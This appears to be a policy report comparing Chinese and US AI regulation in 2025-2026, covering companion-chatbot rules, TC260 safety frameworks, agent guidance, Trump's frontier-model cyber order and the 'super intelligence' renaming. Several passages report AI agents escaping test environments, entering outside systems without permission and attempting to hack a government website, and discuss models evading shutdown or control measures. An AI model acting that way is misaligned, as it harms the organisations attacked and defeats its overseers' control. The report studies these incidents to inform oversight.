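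Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the final rules article by article. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems about to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that they have done so.

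Under China's rules, companion chatbots must meet political requirements as well as protect their users' mental health. The list of prohibited content begins with threats to national security, subversion and separatism. It also includes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

In *Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2026), published in a journal of Sun Yat-sen University, Dong and Wang support special rules for AI companions but consider these rules imprecise. They object that the rules identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and propose also considering mental condition. This is a good point, since a lonely or depressed adult of 35 may be at greater risk than a healthy pensioner. But a provider would have to collect very private information to find out who is depressed.

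The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these measures. In October 2025 the national legislature amended it to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no duty on developers, but it matters because departments writing new measures can now cite a statute that mentions AI risk.

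### What is known of enforcement

By the end of 2024 the CAC had announced 302 filed generative AI services, 238 of them from that year, and by March 2025 the total was 346. These figures show that many companies can complete the procedure, but not how many applications failed or how much companies changed their models to pass.

The CAC has published more about content. In June 2025 it reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement intensified in 2026, mainly because of the labelling rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names two apps that the CAC sanctioned for labelling violations, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance,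 one of the country's largest technology companies.

Fines are a minor threat to a company of that size. Under the companion rules, they range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The power to stop new registrations or close a service is a much more serious threat. The known cases concern labels and content, and none involves a developer whose model could help make a weapon or could evade its operators' control.

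### Frontier risk in Chinese documents

Chinese officials have nevertheless discussed such dangers since 2023. Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to keep it from terrorists and organised criminals. It also opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American restrictions on chips.

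TC260 then added frontier risk to the filing rules in its 2024 document, but only as general advice. It told providers in the opening provisions to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and it also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. Ministers in Seoul described similar behaviour three months later. TC260 gave providers no test for any of these dangers, and none of the 31 risks covers deception by a model or making weapons. The requirements of the 2025 national standard contain no equivalent passage.

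TC260 has given the subject much more space in a series of voluntary frameworks, which it releases each September.

| Document | Legal force | What it contains on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | Human control; misuse by terrorists |
| Basic Safety Requirements, February 2024 | Technical document used for filing | General advice on deception, self-replication and weapons, without a test |
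| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Voluntary | AI escaping human control, as an extreme case |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary | Weapons, human control and emergency shutdown |
| National standard, November 2025 | Recommended, used for filing | No specific requirement |
| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy guidance | Limits on what agents may decide |
| Companion rules, July 2026 | Binding | None |
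| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | AI that improves itself; a separate appendix on agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* proposed technical and managerial measures for different kinds of AI risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the extreme scenarios included AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control, but compares this first version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

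Version 2.0 was more practical. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, points to a warning, new in this version, that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. It wanted people to make the final decisions at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, and TC260 acknowledged that criminals could more easily train malicious models from open ones. Its only countermeasure was to strengthen assessment of the flaws that open models pass on.

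An emergency switch is useful if operators notice the problem in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. It helps less against a model that behaves well until it can avoid being switched off. TC260 treated human control mainly as an engineering and supervision problem, and did not ask developers to prove that a model would accept correction.

The phrase "loss of control" has several meanings in Chinese documents. In version 2.0, TC260 used it both for AI that escapes human control and for dangerous knowledge that spreads beyond the state's reach. In its draft companion rules, the CAC sought to prevent "abuse and loss of control" of emotional chatbots. Counting uses of the phrase would therefore exaggerate official concern about runaway AI.

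Some Chinese experts do mean the stronger sense. According to Sheehan and Singer, the law professor Hong Yanqing thought version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory saw a "major leap" from preventing individual risks to keeping the technology under human control. He made this argument on the CAC's website and mentioned the long-term survival of humanity, so the CAC was at least willing to have the subject discussed under its name.

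In February 2025, China also created the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the British and American institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links it to increasingly concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk. It is called a research network in Chinese, and it has no role in the filing procedure.

### AI Plus and the rules for agents

In August 2025, a few weeks before version 2.0, the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. It set a target of over 70% uptake for new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027. The plan mentions risks such as opaque models, false answers and algorithmic discrimination, but most of it is about using AI. As Dong and Wang point out, the State Council even asked developers to speed up work on companion apps, which the CAC restricted less than a year later.

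The government published guidance on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The business magazine Caixin considers it a supporting document for AI Plus, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry wanted agents used in manufacturing, finance, health care, courts and many other fields, and asked for common protocols so that agents from different companies could work together.

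The three departments also wanted clear limits on what an agent may decide. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the framework in full and explains how the limits would work. Users would keep some decisions, authorise the agent to make others, and leave the rest to it, but they would always have the final say. An office agent might sort documents by itself but need permission to send a payment. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing or product recalls. For office work and entertainment, they would rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on the platforms.

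This system sorts agents by where people use them. This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, because a wrong decision does more harm in a hospital than in a video game. It works less well for an agent that leaves its assigned setting. An office assistant with strong hacking skills would be classed as low-risk, even though it could attack a hospital's network if someone misused it or it exceeded its instructions.

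Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find such scenarios exaggerated because the scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. People can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can switch it off. These precautions are good but work only if the agent can't get around them, and one of the agents in the incidents reported to the British Parliament had broken out of its test environment. Developers therefore also need to test whether a model tries to get around its limits.

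TC260 took up the subject again on 14 September 2026, in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. It wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress would exceed their ability to foresee and control it. The directors of the British institute gave their prime minister a similar warning ten weeks later. Yet TC260 also called promoting innovation the "first priority" and put preventing loss of control last among its five principles.

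Version 3.0 is voluntary, though Mills presents it as a mandate. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed in an interview that it is not compulsory, but said regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge companies (Overseas Chinese Network's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!*, 2026). Voluntary guidance can become binding within about a year, as it did with the labelling rules. Sheehan and Singer expected China to move from voluntary guidance to binding rules much faster than the United States, but by December 2026 China had not done so for weapons or loss of control.

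### China's proposals abroad

China's international proposals on AI now have their own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the organization's aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia.

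The new body is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. At the conference that followed, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and said that AI must remain safe, reliable and controllable. The training places respond to the demand for access that dominated the New Delhi summit and also introduce engineers and officials to Chinese technology.

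China's work on international standards is closer to its domestic rules. In November 2026 the market regulator announced that China and other countries were drafting an international standard on the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *Global AI in November* (2026) lists deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models among those risks. The outcome of the September 2026 meeting between Xi and Trump was closer to the Bletchley agenda. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Such a channel could help keep one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other.

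### Speech, consumers, industry or frontier risk

Sheehan and Singer argue that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary concerns. The filing test is good evidence for this. Violations of socialist core values come first in its list of risks, and a company needs more than twice as many test questions for each type of these violations as for each type of privacy or intellectual property violation. Who must file also depends on a phrase about public opinion.

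Protecting consumers is also a real aim of China's rules, even though the state decides what consumers may read. Censorship does not explain why shopping apps may not charge regular customers more, or why teenagers may not have virtual girlfriends. The lawyer Sarah Zhao sees a change of emphasis in the rules of 2026. In *China's new AI rules*, she writes that earlier regulation focused on content, algorithms and data and gave little guidance on ethics, agents or emotional dependence. *Regulating Human-like AI Interaction* (2026), by Duan, Wang and colleagues, another group at Han Kun, connects the companion rules with new procedures for ethical review and draft rules on digital humans. They think the government is increasingly concerned with AI's effects on people's minds and relationships.

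Industrial policy explains the gaps in the rules, such as the exemption for research, the low fines and the light treatment of office agents, better than it explains the rules themselves. Geopolitechs sums up the approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way", and Sheehan and Singer agree that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. The CAC was already regulating algorithms in 2022 and had chatbot rules in force nine months after ChatGPT appeared. These dates do not support the account in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), in which China moved from focusing solely on technology to focusing on both use and regulation.

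There is also evidence of growing concern about frontier risk, but it comes from a diplomatic initiative, voluntary frameworks and expert commentary. "Product and content" therefore describes the rules that Chinese companies must obey, but not everything that Chinese officials and their advisers worry about. This difference could be temporary, since later rules often build on TC260's work. It could also last, because a strict test of dangerous capabilities would slow the companies that AI Plus depends on, whereas a test of political content mostly affects their chatbots' output.

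A national AI law would help settle the question. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. He wanted developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under lighter rules. If the standards cover development as well as public use, they could end the exemption that has kept unreleased models outside the Interim Measures since 2023.

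## The United States order of June 2026 on advanced AI

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led the US government to return its attention to the dangers of frontier AI. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it could break into computer systems. Eight weeks later Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, signed his own order on advanced AI and cybersecurity.

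### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use, and they used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

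Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program, and writing an exploit that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner has forbidden. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

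The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in searching was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

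These findings support a policy of giving defenders a head start. If models can quickly turn a known flaw into an attack, organisations have less time to install the fix. A seven-month lead also means other developers' models will soon have similar skills, so restricting one model only delays wider access to those skills.

### The draft that Trump would not sign

The White House first intervened without any formal rule. It opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Kevin Hassett,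 Trump's chief economic adviser, went further and suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug". The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medicine, so his comparison implied that AI companies would need a licence to release a model.

The order officials drafted was much milder. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, describes how David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called the president and talked him out of signing. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying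 that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

Trump's advisers and supporters disagreed about the order. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, reportedly wanted him to sign it. Days before the ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives asked for mandatory testing of advanced models.

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text is nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also counts the clause ruling out licensing as an addition, but the same clause appears in the draft published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.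 Sacks was therefore objecting to what a voluntary system might become, since the draft already ruled out a compulsory one.

The law firm Jones Walker took the cut as a sign that opponents of the review saw it as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. There was also a practical argument for a shorter period. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if the government kept each model for the full period, its testers would have about six at a time under the draft and two under the signed order. With fewer models at once, testers could examine each more closely, but some tests may take longer than a month.

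### Defending computers before regulating models

Much of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's own computers. Trump gave the defence department (which his administration calls the Department of War) and the officials responsible for national security systems 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had the same time to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. CISA was also to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get AI tools for cyber defence. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

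The order put the Treasury in charge of creating a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and willing companies. Its staff would coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations did not duplicate or disrupt each other's work. They would also confirm which flaws were real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. This is a sensible response to a model that can find flaws faster than people can fix them. According to The Next Web, the White House later launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate cyber defence that uses AI.

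The order provides no new money for any of this. Trump asked his budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had suitable funds available. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed leader, and that the White House had proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury knows the threats to banks but has less experience of defending hospitals or power stations.

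Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. He created no new offence, because existing laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud already cover such attacks. This part of the order would apply to the man who attacked the hospital, but it would be much less useful against an agent that exceeded its instructions and carried out an attack nobody intended.

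### How a model becomes "covered"

The order's best-known provisions are about new models. They set out a procedure that a developer can choose to follow:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure its hacking ability with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether it reaches a classified threshold.
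3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many reports instead describe them as a wait before public release, including the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Under the order, a company that plans to give banks early access on 1 October might give the government access on 1 September, and then not sell the model to the public until November. The order sets no length for the partners' period, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A developer could also offer the government a single day, or nothing.

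Biden's interim threshold of 10^26 training operations was public and the new one is classified, but the new one directly measures hacking ability, which is what officials are worried about. It would cover a model that used 5 × 10^25 operations and was very good at hacking, whose developer would not have had to report under Biden's threshold. But it would not cover a model that used 2 × 10^26 operations and was good at designing chemical weapons but poor at hacking, which Biden's threshold would have required the developer to report. The new threshold can therefore cover efficient models, but it leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which Trump's own Action Plan had told officials to evaluate.

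Just Security argues that testing should start with hacking because the results are fairly objective, as a model either exploits a flaw or does not. The tests still need constant updating. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked similar partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. A government that tests too early could likewise underestimate a model.

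The section on models ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval for developing or releasing AI models. The White House emphasised the clause in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's partnership with industry and said the administration did not pick winners and losers. But choosing which companies get a powerful model first gives those companies an advantage, as Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned when they read the draft.

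### NSPM-11 and the government as a customer

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced the memorandum Biden signed in October 2024. NSPM-11 is about getting companies' models into government service faster, whereas the order concerns what those models might do to the country's computers.

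According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies are to buy advanced models from several suppliers, build secure computing centres and make sure that systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". The word "controllable" could suggest concern about systems that escape their operators' control. The summary is more specific about the danger of interference by suppliers. Without prior approval, no company may disable, weaken or change an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

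NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted a contract that excluded autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power.

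EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. The White House promises that agencies will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. This promise does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic wanted limits on uses that might be lawful.

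The two documents also give the US defence department a conflict of interest. The department wants the best models quickly, and the NSA, which is part of the department, decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment. Britain has a similar conflict, because its defence ministry helps to assess models it may want to use.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to agree with developers on the details of the voluntary system. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies.

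Some of the contents leaked the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which reduces the risk of testing a weak early version but leaves less time to fix any problems.

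The framework excludes open models, which fits the Action Plan's support for them. But the exclusion creates an odd incentive, because a developer could avoid the review by letting anyone download the model, the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). On 10 September CBS News confirmed that it was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of government records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In October Democrats were still pressing for the text (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret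 AI framework*, 2026).

The administration then refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had made in the lawsuit, The Information reported around the beginning of November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No later report of publication is known.

Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because they could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is less clear why the definitions and the procedure need to be secret. China publishes the pass marks for its chatbot tests, so companies there can work out what they have to do. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters to the British institute, which lost access in September.

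### Voluntary access and compulsory controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports of sensitive technology to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the measure removed the models from public use altogether. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

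The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result a licensing system in all but name and a contradiction of Trump's own order. It is right about the pressure on companies. OpenAI said it was cooperating, but had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The legal contradiction is less clear. The clause against licensing means only that the order's section on models does not authorise a licence, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The clause against licensing therefore gave developers much less protection than it seemed to offer.

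The order reflected a real change in attitude, since a president who had treated safety rules as an obstacle now wanted officials to see dangerous models early. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), in Scientific American, calls the order a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off policy, but the written policy changed less than the attitude did. The 2025 Action Plan had already called for testing frontier models for cyber risks, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already had voluntary agreements with five developers. The main novelty was that the order gave the NSA the decisive role. The White House also imposed curbs on CAISI that month (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), although CAISI was the body that had published some of its findings.

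Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said the order let the White House "kick the can down the road", which is accurate about formal rules. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley, who wanted Congress to pass his bill requiring Energy Department reviews. But the administration did not postpone control of the models themselves, as Anthropic learned within days.

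Frazier and Rozenshtein came closest to predicting what happened. They wrote after the cancelled ceremony that, without an orderly process, officials would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case, and they supported the draft as a remedy. Trump signed nearly the same text, but the government still settled the two most important cases of that June by export directive and by request, though the order's testing process did not exist yet. Continued secrecy since August makes it hard to tell whether decisions have become more regular.

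In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors, and that there are no published criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests under security clearance, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. This would keep the tests secret and add a second opinion. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but many work for the defence department, the NSA's parent department, so they would be less independent of it than of the developers.

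The table answers the five questions twice, because the order and the administration's conduct give different answers to some of them.

| Question | The order of 2 June | What the administration did from June to November |
|---|---|---|
| What does the government say AI is? | A source of national strength whose best models can also hack | The same, and a technology whose export it can restrict |
| Which harm or benefit comes first? | American leadership, and protection from cyberattacks | Keeping dangerous abilities from foreign adversaries |
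| Who or what causes the harm? | Criminals and adversaries, helped by a model's capability | Mainly foreign users |
| What does it regulate? | Federal agencies' security; nothing compulsory for developers | Access to particular models, by directive or request |
| Which body acts? | The NSA on models, the Treasury and CISA on defence | The Commerce Department and the White House, with a secret framework |

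## The United States renames AI "super intelligence"

In September 2026, news reports described AI agents run by OpenAI that had accessed federal data and tried to hack a government website. Trump's June order had prepared agencies for criminals and foreign adversaries who might use American models, but it had treated OpenAI, an American developer, as a partner. On 29 September, Trump signed an order that changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". The same day, he signed an accord in which six technology executives promised to control their models.

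### From a speech to an order in about a week

Other developers had disclosed similar incidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also reported an incident. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the order that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

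Trump had proposed the new name about a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, for reasons unrelated to these failures. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), he then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The poll did not include the old name, and the order cites no other consultation.

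The White House added in a fact sheet that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This is a fair reading, since John McCarthy and three colleagues used the term in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, where they suggested that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. But both official reasons are about prestige. A grander name suits a president who wants people to buy and use the technology, and who said that day that he would not "stifle" something he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. The renaming therefore frames AI as an opportunity, although the new name sounds like a warning to many AI researchers.

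### What the order changes

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, requires executive branch agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" from now on in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Statutes also keep the old term, because only Congress can change them. The standards body NIST has already said it is updating its communications.

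The new name covers the same systems as the old one. The order uses the definition of AI in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes a spam filter, which predicts which emails are junk in order to meet the objective people gave it of keeping junk out. A federal hospital for veterans that publishes a report on its spam filter is now supposed to call the filter super intelligence.

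The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits badly with the incidents of 2026, in which agents did things nobody had asked for. A court would probably still apply the definition to such an agent, since people had given it some initial objective. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its own definition in 2023 and now refers to explicit or implicit objectives, which avoids the question of who set them.

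Companies that deal with the government now have to follow two vocabularies. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's guide to the order, that federal documents will use the term "SI" while statutes, state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires keep using "AI". The two terms may mean the same systems in some settings but not in others. Suppose a small firm sells a federal clinic appointment software that predicts how long each appointment will last, and receives a form asking whether the product contains SI. The right answer is probably yes, but the firm's staff answer no because they take SI to mean machines cleverer than people.

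Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. He could have sent the president a draft without publishing it.

Kratsios had to choose how broadly to define "super intelligence." A definition limited to highly capable models would give Congress a category that federal law lacks and bring the official term closer to its ordinary meaning. But if it replaced the current definition of AI, ordinary systems that decide who gets a benefit might fall outside rules that now cover them. A definition as broad as the current one would avoid that problem and change only the name.

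### The older meaning of superintelligence

Researchers already used "superintelligence", as one word, in a much narrower sense. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good argued that it could build still better machines and start an "intelligence explosion". His argument is an early form of the worry about recursive self-improvement that the directors of the British AI Security Institute raised in November 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its best-known definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

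The US government now has two official categories, and neither matches this older meaning.

| Term | What qualifies | A spam filter | Claude Mythos Preview | A machine far better than people at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super intelligence, order of September 2026 | Anything the statute defines as AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covered frontier model, order of June 2026 | A classified level of hacking ability | No | Probably | Probably, if its developer asks for an assessment |
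| Superintelligence, older meaning | Far beyond human ability in almost every field | No | No | Yes |

The official term differs from the older "superintelligence" only by a space, and the two sound the same in speech. Even the summary at the top of Dickey's article prints the official term as one word. Confusion is likely to be worst in arguments about policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. If the term were read using the American order's definition, the ban would cover spam filters. At about the time of the order, the British minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, while American agencies were preparing to use "super intelligence" on their websites.

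The renaming can also mislead anyone who studies official language by counting words. From October 2026, a count would show American agencies writing much less about AI and far more about super intelligence, even if what they feared or regulated had not changed. A count could also miss a real increase in concern about machines that surpass people, because officials now use the usual term for such machines to mean AI in general.

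### The White House accord

Trump and executives from six companies signed the accord after a lunch at the White House. Five of the companies develop frontier models: OpenAI (represented by its president, Greg Brockman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk). Jensen Huang signed for the sixth, the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's CAISI, did not sign. The accord added Meta, a major developer that had no such agreement in May.

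The text is about a page long, with the signatures on a separate page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. The companies accept that each is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and promise four layers of control. A hypothetical incident shows how these should work: during a test, a new model escapes its isolated environment and starts probing a supplier's server.

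1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, looking for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking. They should detect the traffic to the supplier's server.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. It might find that engineers had switched off an alarm to speed up testing.
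3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and might notice that engineers often switch off that alarm.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company corrects the fault.

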